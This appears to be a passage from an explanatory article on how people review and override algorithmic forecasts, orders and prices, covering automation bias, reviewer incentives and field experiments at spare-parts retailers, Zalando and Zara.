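With the weakest machine, the new information adds about 2 points and double-counting subtracts about 4, so the planner would do better without looking at the machine's probability. With 6 cues, the machine helps, but double-counting wastes most of the benefit. With 9 cues, the machine alone does slightly better than the planner who uses it.

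In the model, even a weak machine helps if less than half of its information overlaps with the person's. If more than half overlaps, the machine must reach a minimum quality to help, and that minimum rises with the overlap. At very high overlap, the person with the machine never outperforms whichever of the two is better alone.

Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as a machine improves, as long as it keeps using the same kinds of sources. If so, a better model of past sales won't remove the problem for a planner who studies the same sales history. They leave measuring overlap in real settings to later research, so nobody can yet say where a typical demand planner falls in the table.

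The person in this model only neglects the overlap between their information and the software's. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, and the two errors can offset each other. In the late delivery example, the software's estimate of 80 percent is right if it has already used the shipping records. A planner who reads the same records, comes to 70 percent and neglects the overlap will answer 90 percent if she gives the software full weight, but 82 percent if she gives it half, so training her to trust the software more would make her answer worse. If she had misread the records and come to 30 percent, the same training would improve her answer from 46 to 63 percent. Telling her which records the software uses would help in both cases, as long as she then stopped counting her own reading of them.

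### Weak signals, strong signals and changing series

Research unrelated to machines offers some help in predicting which way people will err. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, start from the idea that people know which direction new evidence should move their beliefs, but not exactly how far. They predicted that people would therefore overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, and found this pattern in abstract experiments, in a more natural experiment, and in sports betting and financial markets.

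Suppose a planner treats every warning as moderately strong and raises her estimate from 50 to 65 percent each time. She reacts too much to a warning that justifies 55 percent and too little to one that justifies 95 percent.

The fact-checkers only partly fit this pattern. They would have done better to follow the AI when its figure was close to 0 or 100 percent, as the theory predicts, but mostly because they trusted their own evidence too much. They responded almost correctly to the AI's figure. One reason may be that a probability already gives the strength of the evidence, so they didn't have to guess it. Readers do have to guess it from a label such as "high risk", so errors of this kind could well be larger with labels.

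How people react also depends on the question they are answering. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information for two tasks. People reacted too little when they inferred the underlying state, such as whether a company is good or bad, but too much when they revised a forecast. The radiologists and fact-checkers were inferring a state, so their under-reaction may not carry over to a planner revising a sales forecast.

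The closest evidence on sales forecasts comes from an experiment in *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, 2011). Participants overreacted to noise in stable series and underreacted to real change in unstable ones. The researchers attribute both errors to system neglect, which means focusing on the latest signal and paying too little attention to the process that produced it.

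A simple forecasting rule shows how this works:

new forecast = old forecast + a × (latest sales − old forecast)

Suppose the forecast for two products was 100 tins and each sold 130. The planner adds a share of the 30-tin error, a, to the old forecast. Demand for the first product rarely shifts, so the extra 30 tins are mostly noise and the best value of a might be 0.1, for a new forecast of 103. Demand for the second product shifts often and stays at its new level, so the best value might be 0.9, for a new forecast of 127. A planner who uses 0.5 for both will forecast 115, which is 12 tins too high for the first product and 12 too low for the second. Using the same value for both is much like naive advice weighting.

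Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, report that over-response is more common overall in surveys of economic and financial forecasts, but forecasters under-respond more when changes in a series tend to last and when the forecast covers a shorter period. Limited attention may cause both. In a model by Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, people simplify what they see and process it imprecisely, which leads them to over-respond when the setting is complex and the signals are noisy.

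System neglect could also affect how people judge the machine, although Kremer and colleagues did not test this. A good forecasting system has bad weeks by chance, and a planner who overreacts to noise will lose faith in it after one, much as participants did in the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. If the system's accuracy really falls, say because a new competitor has changed local shopping habits, the same planner may be too slow to stop relying on it.

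## Why reviewers miss the machine's errors

Reviewers miss some errors because they give the machine's figure the wrong weight, and others because they don't examine the output at all. In experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, a list of the software's inputs helped people combine two forecasts, but such a list can't help a manager who approves forty orders without reading them.

### Not checking, and following the machine anyway

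Complacency means checking a machine's output less because it is usually right. Automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues measured among the West Point cadets, means following the machine even when available evidence shows it is wrong. In the tomato example, the extra zero in the stock record leads the software to propose ordering no tins. A manager who approves the whole list without opening the tomato line is complacent. If the manager has just seen the half-empty shelf, reads the proposal and approves it anyway, assuming the software has better information, that is automation bias.

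In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied automation bias in a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. They made errors of omission, missing events that the aid failed to announce, and errors of commission, following the aid's recommendations even though their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

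Complacency is often hard to tell from automation bias, because someone who follows a bad recommendation may have seen the contrary evidence and discounted it, or may never have looked. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They found complacency mainly where other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they normally do for a store manager.

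Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, so how much they say they trust a system doesn't reliably predict how much they rely on it. For example, a manager who thinks the planning software is poor may still approve all its plans when busy.

### Ten wrong plans in a thousand

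Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 plans, of which 10 are wrong. She flags 60 percent of the wrong plans and 5 percent of the sound ones, and a colleague investigates every flag. She catches six errors and misses four. She also flags an average of 49.5 of the 990 sound plans, so 89 percent of her 55.5 flags are false alarms.

The table shows how the same reviewer's results change when the machine makes more or fewer errors. In the last two columns, a plan counts as correctly judged if she flags it when it is wrong or passes it when it is sound.

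| Wrong plans in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | False alarms as share of flags | Correctly judged by her | Correctly judged by approving everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 45 | 43% | 91.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 49.5 | 89% | 94.7% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50 | 99% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

Her skill is the same in every row, but when one plan in 1,000 is wrong, she raises about 83 false flags for each correct one. A firm that scored reviewers by the share of plans they judged correctly would also rank her below someone who approved every plan, unless the machine made many errors.

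In practice, she would probably miss a larger share of the errors when they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that people searching images missed far more targets when only 1 or 2 percent of the images contained one than when half did. They could still see the targets about as well, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. If the reviewer with 10 wrong plans did the same, she might flag 1 percent of the sound plans and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Her false alarms would fall from about 50 to 10, but she would miss seven of the 10 wrong plans.

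Checking also takes time. Suppose she needs 3 minutes to read a plan, her colleague needs 20 minutes to investigate a flag, and an hour of either person's work costs $30. With 10 wrong plans, the check takes 68.5 hours and costs about $2,050. If each wrong plan would lose the firm $2,000, catching six saves $12,000, so the check is well worth doing. With one wrong plan, the check costs nearly as much but saves only $1,200 on average. The firm should then check less too, unless a wrong plan would cost it more than about $3,300.

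The reviewer's incentives differ from the firm's. She spends 50 hours reading the plans, and her colleague tells her about every false alarm. She may hear nothing of the four errors she missed, especially if they surface weeks later in another department. If she has other work to do, she can sensibly approve all 1,000 plans unread, even though 10 of them are wrong and this costs the firm nearly $10,000.

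### Recruiters with a better algorithm

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this conflict. In the model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good enough to interview. She can follow an AI's signal without effort, or make an effort that always reveals the right answer.

Suppose a reviewer can always find the right answer by checking, but dislikes the effort as much as a 15-point drop in her chance of being right. Checking is then worth 100 − 15 = 85 to her. If the AI leaves her 90 percent sure, she follows it and is wrong one time in ten. If a weaker AI leaves her 80 percent sure, she checks and is always right. The better AI therefore leads to more errors, even though she makes the best choice for herself each time.

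Dell’Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters from an online platform to review 44 job applications each. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes a mathematics test, so he knew how good each candidate was at mathematics. The recruiters had to pick candidates on mathematical ability alone. He paid them their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

One group worked without AI. Each of the other three had a different AI, which was right about 75 percent, 85 percent or almost 100 percent of the time, and the recruiters knew how accurate theirs was. All the recruiters did the first four applications unaided, and those with an AI used it for the remaining 40. They learned the right answer after each of the first 12 applications, and only the last 32 counted. For each group with an AI, the table shows the average of the group without one plus the estimated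 effect of that AI. The score combines whether a decision was right with how confident the recruiter was, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| AI's accuracy | Correct decisions | Score | Seconds per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.1 | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 7.4 | 30 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Almost 100% | 84.8% | 7.8 | 19 |

Recruiters spent about ten seconds longer on each application when they had the weakest AI, a large and statistically clear difference. The evidence that they also made better decisions than recruiters with the 85 percent AI is weak. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). On the score that includes confidence, the p-value is 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis adjusts for.

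Recruiters spent about as long on each application with the 85 percent AI as with no AI, so it is more accurate to say that the weaker AI put them on their guard than that the better one made them lazier. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that the descriptions of the AIs differed in more than the percentage. The weaker one was described as performing "well" with "some mistakes", and the better one as performing "very well" with "a few", so the wording may have produced some of the effect.

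Collins also points out that the recruiters who used the 85 percent AI would have scored more than ten points higher if they had accepted every recommendation. Even the recruiters who knew that their AI was right over 99 percent of the time departed from it in about 15 percent of cases. In the model, effort reveals the truth, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. A firm that chose a worse AI to keep its reviewers alert would get more machine errors, and this experiment gives little reason to expect better decisions.

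The scored part of the task also took most recruiters only ten to fifteen minutes, and their accuracy was no lower in the second half than in the first. The experiment can't show what happens to someone who has seen a system work well every day for a year.

### Errors that attention can't find

Reviewers can also miss errors even when they work hard. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Dietvorst and colleagues used the same kind of task in their 2018 experiments on adjustable models. For each of 20 students, participants received a recommendation from either a statistical model or an earlier participant. The researchers had picked recommendations that differed by at most two percentiles between the two sources.

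Of these people, 184 could change the recommendation, which was already entered in the answer box. They changed it 63 percent of the time, but their answers were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the 108 people who had to accept the recommendations.

Participants in Sele and Chugunova's study were also slightly less likely to change the worst recommendations. The researchers counted a recommendation as badly wrong if its error was in the top quarter, which meant it was off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60 percent of these and 64 percent of the others. When they changed a recommendation, they moved the badly wrong ones by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. The researchers conclude that the human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

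But participants may have had no way to tell which recommendations were bad. They saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, and they got no feedback. If a student from a poor family who had few academic ambitions scored in the top tenth, nothing on the screen would have shown it. The four-point difference is small and matters less than the finding that people did not intervene more often when the error was large.

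As in the broken-leg problem, a reviewer needs evidence that the machine lacks to catch its error, or at least a way to see that it has misused the evidence it has. Staff who have such evidence sometimes catch errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on a child-welfare hotline, where workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

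Experts don't always defer to a machine either. In an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university, Lee and colleagues built two equally accurate models that placed over 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. They randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. This suggests that the officers relied mainly on the essays, references and other material, though the result would have been the same if they had ignored the score entirely. The experiment did not test whether they noticed wrong scores, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer.

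### The operator who no longer practises

Complacency can set in within weeks, and long use of a reliable machine also gradually erodes people's ability to step in when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the work it least prepares them for. Designers automate the routine part of a job and keep a person for the failures they couldn't foresee. But people stay skilled by doing routine work, and they know the current state of a process because they have been running it. As the machine does more of the job, they lose the practice and knowledge they need when it fails.

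A grocery clerk who ordered tinned tomatoes by hand for ten years knows that a week without a delivery is odd, and roughly how many tins to order if the system goes down. A successor who has only ever approved the system's proposals may read every line with care and still not recognise a strange one. Even if he does, he may not know what to order instead. Telling him to pay more attention won't help with either problem.

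Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely get to practise. She also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand. The system may therefore look safe for years because it relies on their manual skills, even though nobody is replacing those skills.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents, whose users may approve so many requests that they stop reading them. They cite research in which software developers who supervised coding agents became distant from the code and struggled to find and fix even simple faults. Much of their evidence is recent and some is self-reported, so it supports Bainbridge's argument but doesn't show how fast skills decline.

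### What a decision leaves hidden

Reviewers often can't learn from experience how good the machine is. If a recruiter rejects a candidate whom the software recommended, nobody finds out how that candidate would have performed. Learning is easier in sales forecasting, because a planner who raises an order from 84 tins to 120 and sells 90 can see that 84 would have been too few.

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) modelled a doctor who uses a machine's help to decide whether to perform biopsies. She learns whether a patient was ill only if she performs the biopsy, and she changes her opinion of the machine only in those cases.

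Here is a simple version with invented numbers. The machine is one of two types, and the doctor doesn't know which:

- The better type recommends a biopsy for 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones.
- The worse type recommends a biopsy for 60 percent of ill patients and 20 percent of healthy ones.

The doctor's own judgment lies between the two machines. Suppose she has the better machine and starts by following it. Of 1,000 patients, 50 are ill. The machine recommends 140 biopsies, which find illness in 45 patients and nothing in 95. The better machine is 1.5 times as likely as the worse one to flag an ill patient (90 percent against 60), so each illness found multiplies the odds that she has the better machine by 1.5. It is half as likely to flag a healthy patient (10 percent against 20), so each needless biopsy halves those odds. After 45 increases and 95 halvings, she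 is convinced that she has the worse machine.

She is wrong because she never counts the 855 healthy patients whom the machine correctly left alone. Each should have multiplied the odds by 90/80, or 1.125. Together they outweigh all the needless biopsies, even after she allows for the five ill patients the machine missed.

Once the doctor has lost enough faith in the machine, she follows her own judgment and biopsies patients the machine would have left alone. She can now see when it was right to pass somebody over, so her opinion of it recovers. She starts to follow it again, sees mostly false alarms, and loses faith once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that under such conditions the doctor never settles whether the machine is better than she is, however many patients she sees. When illness is common, she can instead become permanently convinced that the machine is better when it is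 actually worse, because she sees the illnesses it finds but not the ones it misses.

In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, an article from the researchers' own business school, de Véricourt concludes that people who keep overriding a machine may lack the evidence to judge it, rather than distrust machines in general. The result depends on the assumption that the doctor learns only from biopsies. Even without performing any, she could count how often the machine recommends one. In the example, it would do so for 14 percent of patients if it were the better type of machine and 22 percent if it were the worse.

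A reviewer of plans gets similarly one-sided feedback. Somebody investigates every plan she flags, so she hears about her false alarms, but nobody checks the plans she passes for errors she missed. She therefore learns to flag fewer plans, whether or not that makes her reviews more accurate.

### Training, pauses and planted errors

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss mental shortcuts and too much trust as two explanations of automation bias. People who take shortcuts may need something that slows them down, while people who trust the machine too much need to see it fail.

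Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Training can still teach a reviewer what a normal plan looks like, but these findings suggest that warning people to stay alert achieves little.

Making people think before they accept advice has worked better than giving them an explanation with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs in which people had to wait for an AI's suggestion, ask for it, or make their own decision first. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But they rated the most helpful designs worst, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful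 thinking. A firm that adds a forced pause can therefore expect complaints, and the reviewers who least enjoy such thinking may gain least from it.

Whether reviewers see the machine's advice before or after making their own judgment seems to matter too. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. RisCanvi's users see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They agree with it 96.8 percent of the time, though that figure alone doesn't prove neglect, since people should usually agree with a system when it is right. The experiments varied whether participants saw the advice before or after judging the case themselves. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly when they saw it first. But asking for a judgment first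 means somebody has to work through every case, so the firm loses much of the time it hoped to save.

A firm can make up for the rarity of real errors by planting some. Suppose it secretly adds 40 wrong plans to the 1,000 the reviewer sees. If she still flags 60 percent of wrong plans and 5 percent of sound ones, she makes 30 correct flags and 49.5 false ones, so the share of false alarms falls from 89 to 62 percent. She also gets regular proof that there are errors to find. The firm has to catch the 16 planted errors she misses before they reach a store.

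The experiments by Wolfe and colleagues give this idea some support. Several attempts to make people report rare targets more readily failed, but short bursts of retraining with common targets and immediate feedback succeeded. People then kept reporting targets more readily for a while after targets became rare again. They were searching for objects in pictures, so the result may not carry over to a reviewer who has to understand a plan.

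Planting errors also lets a firm measure its reviewers. If 1,000 plans contain 10 real errors, and the firm can't know about the ones nobody noticed, it can't tell a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors from one who catches 20 percent. If it plants 50 errors and a reviewer finds 30, it can estimate that she catches roughly 46 to 74 percent. The estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones, and a firm can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of.

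None of these measures preserves the skills that Bainbridge worried about. Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations set up procedures to maintain people's expertise. They also propose rotating reviewers to protect their attention and training them to recognise fatigue, but they do not test any of these ideas. A grocer could cheaply try to maintain expertise by having each manager work out a few orders by hand every week before seeing the system's figures. This would also give the grocer a record of what its managers would have ordered without the machine.

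## What overriding orders and prices does to profit

Managers mostly override the orders and prices that look unusual to them, so a firm can't learn how overrides affect profit by comparing the cases its managers changed with the ones they left alone. Suppose a firm earns an average of $50 on orders that managers accept and $30 on orders they change. The overrides appear to reduce profit, but if managers mainly changed difficult orders that would have earned an average of only $20 at the software's recommended quantity, the overrides increased profit by an average of $10 per order.

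Overrides of orders and prices are harder to judge than overrides of forecasts. A firm can compare both the software's forecast and the planner's with actual sales, but only one order or price takes effect. If a manager cuts the price of a dress from €50 to €35, nobody sees how many customers would have bought it at €50. The most reliable way to measure the effect of overrides is to allow them for randomly chosen products or stores and block them for the rest. A few retailers have done this, with mixed results.

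### Two experiments with spare parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer had built a tool that found slow-selling parts and recommended removing them from its stores. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the tool forecast demand for each part in each store using data including local car registrations, weather and past sales. The retailer's merchants, who decide what its stores stock, rejected more than half of the recommendations.

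In a 12-month experiment covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, where it removed the parts. Overrides reduced profitability by an average of 5.77 percent. The retailer selected the stores separately for each part, so this figure seems to describe profit on those parts, not the profit of whole stores. The figure is also uncertain, because its p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10 in most of the researchers' additional checks.

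Merchants' overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent on growth-stage products, which are new to the market, but reduced it on mature and declining products, which were the vast majority. A plausible explanation from George Mason University is that merchants could get sales information from manufacturers that the tool didn't have. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts from a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore knows how a new part is selling before an independent retailer has much of a sales record for it. Interviews suggested that merchants often asked manufacturers for this information.

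Kesavan and colleagues tested another kind of intervention at a chain of spare-parts shops, where merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. (The chain may be the first retailer, since Kesavan and Kushwaha were planning further experiments there.) The researchers compared products whose forecasts merchants could change with products that the system handled alone, and found that the adjustments raised profit by 4.92 percent on average. The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele describes 17,476 products from 96 suppliers, managed by 24 merchants. During the experiment, the average product was added to about 5 stores and removed from about 21.

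### Was it the input or the products?

One explanation for the opposite results is that correcting an algorithm's input works better than rejecting its output. Suppose stocking a part in a store costs $40 a year, and each sale earns $20 before that cost. The tool forecasts 1.5 sales a year in each of 30 stores and 0.5 in each of 70 others, so it recommends removing the part from all 100. A merchant then learns from the supplier that the part is failing more often than expected, and correctly concludes that demand will be 50 percent higher than forecast.

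If she raises the forecasts, they become 2.25 sales in each of the 30 stores and 0.75 in each of the other 70. The tool then keeps the part only in the 30 stores, where it earns the firm $5 per store, or $150 in total. If she instead rejects the recommendation for all 100 stores, the firm still earns the $150 but loses $25 in each of the other 70, which leaves it $1,600 worse off than if it had removed the part everywhere. Her information was right in both cases, but changing the forecast allowed the tool to apply it to each store separately.

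The experiments don't test this explanation directly, because neither gave some merchants control of the input and others control of the output. They also covered different products. In the removal experiment, the tool had picked out parts selling poorly, and a merchant's override could only keep them on the shelf. In the forecast experiment, merchants could adjust forecasts for products entering stores as well as those leaving.

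A larger share of new products can't explain the better result. Only 521 of the 17,476 products (3 percent) in the forecast experiment were at the growth stage, and merchants also raised profit on established products with high margins. But the experiments may have differed in how much money the products made. Kesavan and colleagues sorted their products into ten equal groups by the gross margin each had earned in the previous year (units sold times margin per unit). About two-thirds of the total gain from adjustments came from the top group, and 97 percent from the top two. In the third and fourth groups from the bottom, adjustments reduced profit.

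Parts that a tool flags for poor sales probably include few from those top two groups. The merchants in the removal experiment might therefore have lost money even if they had been changing forecasts, because they were working on the wrong products. Both explanations could be true, and telling them apart would require an experiment that varied the kind of control for the same parts.

Which groups the gain comes from matters more to the firm than the average gain. In four of the ten groups, adjustments lowered profit on average, though in one of them the loss was too small to distinguish from chance. By the researchers' figures, blocking adjustments in those four groups would have raised the total gain by only about 10 percent, but it would also have freed merchants from reviewing 40 percent of the products.

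### Motivation, opportunity and ability

Kesavan and colleagues found that merchants' adjustments helped profit more on high-margin products, growth-stage products and products from large suppliers. They attribute these differences to the merchants' motivation, opportunity and ability, using a product's margin to represent motivation, its newness to represent opportunity, and the size of its supplier to represent ability.

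The evidence is strongest for opportunity. Merchants' changes cut the average squared forecast error, adjusted for the number of stores, from 5.98 to 2.35 on growth-stage products, but only from 2.26 to 2.25 on established ones. This fits the removal experiment, where merchants also did best on new parts. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a researcher's summary of work at a large retailer, also reports that managers improved forecasts when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high.

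Merchants' motivation is harder to assess. Among established products, they overrode the forecasts for 82 percent of the high-margin ones and 79 percent of the low-margin ones. That gap should have been wider if they were saving their effort for the products that mattered most. They did make larger changes to the high-margin forecasts, averaging 17 percent compared with 13 percent for the low-margin ones.

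An equally good correction may also be worth more on a product that earns more. This can only be part of the explanation, because the corrections were also better on high-margin products. Merchants reduced the squared error on those products from 2.55 to 1.81, while on low-margin products it rose from 2.18 to 2.69, though that rise could be chance. Merchants may have thought harder about high-margin products, or suppliers may have told them more about those products, in which case margin partly reflects merchants' ability to make good corrections.

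### When a worse forecast earns more

A merchant's adjustment can contain useful information and still make forecasts less accurate. The web appendix shows why. The error of the adjusted forecast is the software's error plus the adjustment, so

variance after = variance before + variance of adjustments + 2 × covariance of adjustments and software's errors

The variance of the adjustments is always positive, so every round of adjustment adds some noise. The covariance is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low. Adjustments reduce the total only if the covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than half the variance of the adjustments.

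In the forecast experiment, the adjustments had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance of −2,065 with the software's errors. They therefore reduced the variance of the errors by about 1,770 (2 × 2,065 − 2,361). The average adjustment was only 0.32, so merchants must have known something about which forecasts were too high and which were too low, rather than just correcting a constant bias. Some of that knowledge may have come from suppliers, and some from noticing forecasts that looked wrong.

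Changes in profit did not always match changes in accuracy. Adjustments improved profit more on products from large suppliers than on other products, but the squared error for the large suppliers' products fell only from 1.64 to 1.49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kesavan and colleagues conclude that a firm should measure how adjustments affect operations as well as accuracy.

A less accurate forecast can be more profitable because forecasting too low can cost more than forecasting too high. A driver whose car won't start will go to another shop if the part is out of stock, while a surplus part can wait on the shelf. Suppose a store loses $60 for each sale it misses and pays $10 to hold each part it doesn't sell. The software forecasts demand of 4 parts, the merchant forecasts 7, and customers want 5. Stocking 4 would cost the store $60 and stocking 7 would cost it $20,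 so the merchant's forecast leaves the store $40 better off even though it is twice as far from actual demand.

A forecast like hers contains a hidden safety margin, and other people may read the number as expected sales, as happened with the British retailer's planners. If the algorithm already adds its own margin, the store will count it twice. So when merchants' changes raise profit without improving accuracy, the algorithm may be using less accurate costs than the merchants are, and correcting those costs may be the lasting remedy.

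### Discounts at Zalando

In both experiments on parts, merchants decided what to stock. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tested overrides of prices at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*. Three of the four researchers worked for the company.

Each week, Zalando's software predicts demand for every product in every country at 15 discount levels. An optimiser then chooses discounts between 0 and 70 percent that should maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. The discounts must also stay within safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next.

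Category managers, who follow one part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then replace the algorithm's discount with a larger one, but they can't raise a price. They overrode about 7 percent of daily prices, and those products brought in about 15 percent of revenue and 7 percent of profit.

Before running the experiments, the researchers rated each proposed override with a measure the firm already used, the difference between the predicted profit margins at the algorithm's price and at the manager's price. To limit the risk to the business, they used only the worst-rated half of the overrides in a 15-day pilot, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. The company blocked the overrides for a random selection of product groups and let the rest through, without telling the category managers.

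The main experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time, the company blocked every override in the randomly chosen groups, whatever its rating. The table shows how blocking affected the products managers had wanted to discount.

| Overrides blocked | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot: worse-rated half | −65% | −60% | +237% |
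| Main experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Main experiment: worse-rated half | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Main experiment: better-rated half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

Blocking the better-rated overrides reduced profit on those products by 32 percent, which means the managers' overrides had raised profit by about 47 percent over what the algorithm's prices would have earned. A ban on all overrides would have eliminated that gain.

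Blocking all overrides had no statistically significant average effect on profit, but the data are compatible with anything from a 29 percent fall to a 4 percent rise. Across all products, including the great majority that nobody had tried to override, profit fell by 3.6 percent, which could also be chance.

The pilot's 237 percent rise in profit is hard to interpret because of the base it is measured against. Huelden and colleagues divide the change in profit by the size of the profit or loss they would have expected without blocking. They mention that they expected a profit on one half of the pilot's products and a loss on the other, which partly cancel out and make the base small. A rise of 237 percent could mean that a profit of €100 became €337, or that a loss of €100 became a profit of €137.

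The main experiment is a better guide to what a firm could expect. Its worse-rated half contained the same kind of override as the pilot, but blocking these raised profit by only 11 percent, with a plausible range from a 9 percent fall to a 30 percent rise. The researchers suggest that the sample was too small to show a significant effect, which may be true but doesn't explain the gap between 11 percent and the pilot's 237 percent. The size of the base from which each percentage is calculated probably explains some of it, and the experiments also took place at different times and in different sets of countries.

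Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Category managers often cut prices because too much stock is left. If the company blocks the discount and sells 39 percent fewer units, it still owns the unsold clothes and may have to sell them for less at the end of the season. Unless the profit figures account for this, they make blocking look better than it is.

### One discount for every country

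Zalando's algorithm sets a separate price for each country, but category managers always propose the same discount everywhere, since they could hardly tailor discounts by country with tens of thousands of products to watch. Applying one discount everywhere can make an otherwise good proposal costly.

Suppose a coat costs the firm €50 and sells for €100. In Sweden, 100 people would buy it at full price and 120 at a 30 percent discount. In Italy, 10 would buy it at full price and 60 at the discount.

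| Discount | Profit in Sweden | Profit in Italy | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | €5,000 | €500 | €5,500 |
| 30% in both countries | €2,400 | €1,200 | €3,600 |
| 30% in Italy only | €5,000 | €1,200 | €6,200 |

A manager who notices the unsold coats in Italy is right to want a discount there. But if she can only discount them everywhere, she gains €700 in Italy and loses €2,600 in Sweden. Huelden and colleagues found that blocking overrides made prices vary more between countries, which confirms that managers' discounts were more uniform than the algorithm's. The finding doesn't show how much of the lost profit came from this uniformity. Having managers specify the country for each override would be one way to find out.

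A second group, the pricing managers, approves the proposals for each country, but their check is too coarse to catch such a mistake. They accept or reject whole batches, which can contain thousands of products, and look only at whether the overall discount fits the country's business limits. This can protect the country's budget, but nobody reviews the individual prices. If one garment in a batch of 5,000 gets a discount of 70 percent instead of the correct 20, the average discount rises by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

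### How software can recognise a bad override

Huelden and colleagues believe that safety limits explain why the firm's own forecasts could pick out the overrides that made money. Without these limits, the software would have chosen the manager's price itself if it predicted a higher profit at that price. For example, the optimiser may predict that a 50 percent discount would be best for a jacket, but a limit on weekly changes keeps the discount to 30 percent. When a manager who knows the fashion market also asks for 50 percent, two fairly independent judgments agree, and it is reasonable to go beyond the limit.

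On this account, managers contributed partly by allowing changes that the software already favoured but the limits prevented. The firm might get some of the same profit by loosening the limits, but it would lose the second opinion that makes a large change safer. The experiments can't show how much of the gain came from the managers' knowledge of fashion and how much from escaping the limits, because the same overrides involved both.

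The rating can also undervalue overrides based on information the software lacks. A manager who sees a trend that isn't yet in the sales data will propose a discount that the software predicts will do badly, so her override will get a low rating. The rating sorted overrides well on average, but the worse-rated half probably still contained some good ones. A firm that used the rating as a filter, as the researchers recommend, would need to keep approving a few low-rated overrides at random to estimate how many good ones it would otherwise reject.

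### What managers watch, and what they earn

Fashion managers elsewhere also lean towards discounts. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied clearance sales at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, after it introduced a tool that recommended price cuts each week. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the tool increased clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. Zara then offered it to all its country managers and left the final decision to them.

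In the winter 2010 sales, managers in the 34 countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61 percent of the tool's price recommendations. In the 22 countries where franchisees ran them, managers followed 46 percent, and 39 percent of the time they set a lower price than the tool recommended. The typical disagreement was about whether to cut the price at all that week. Across all decisions, the tool's median recommended cut was zero, and the managers' median cut was 20 percent.

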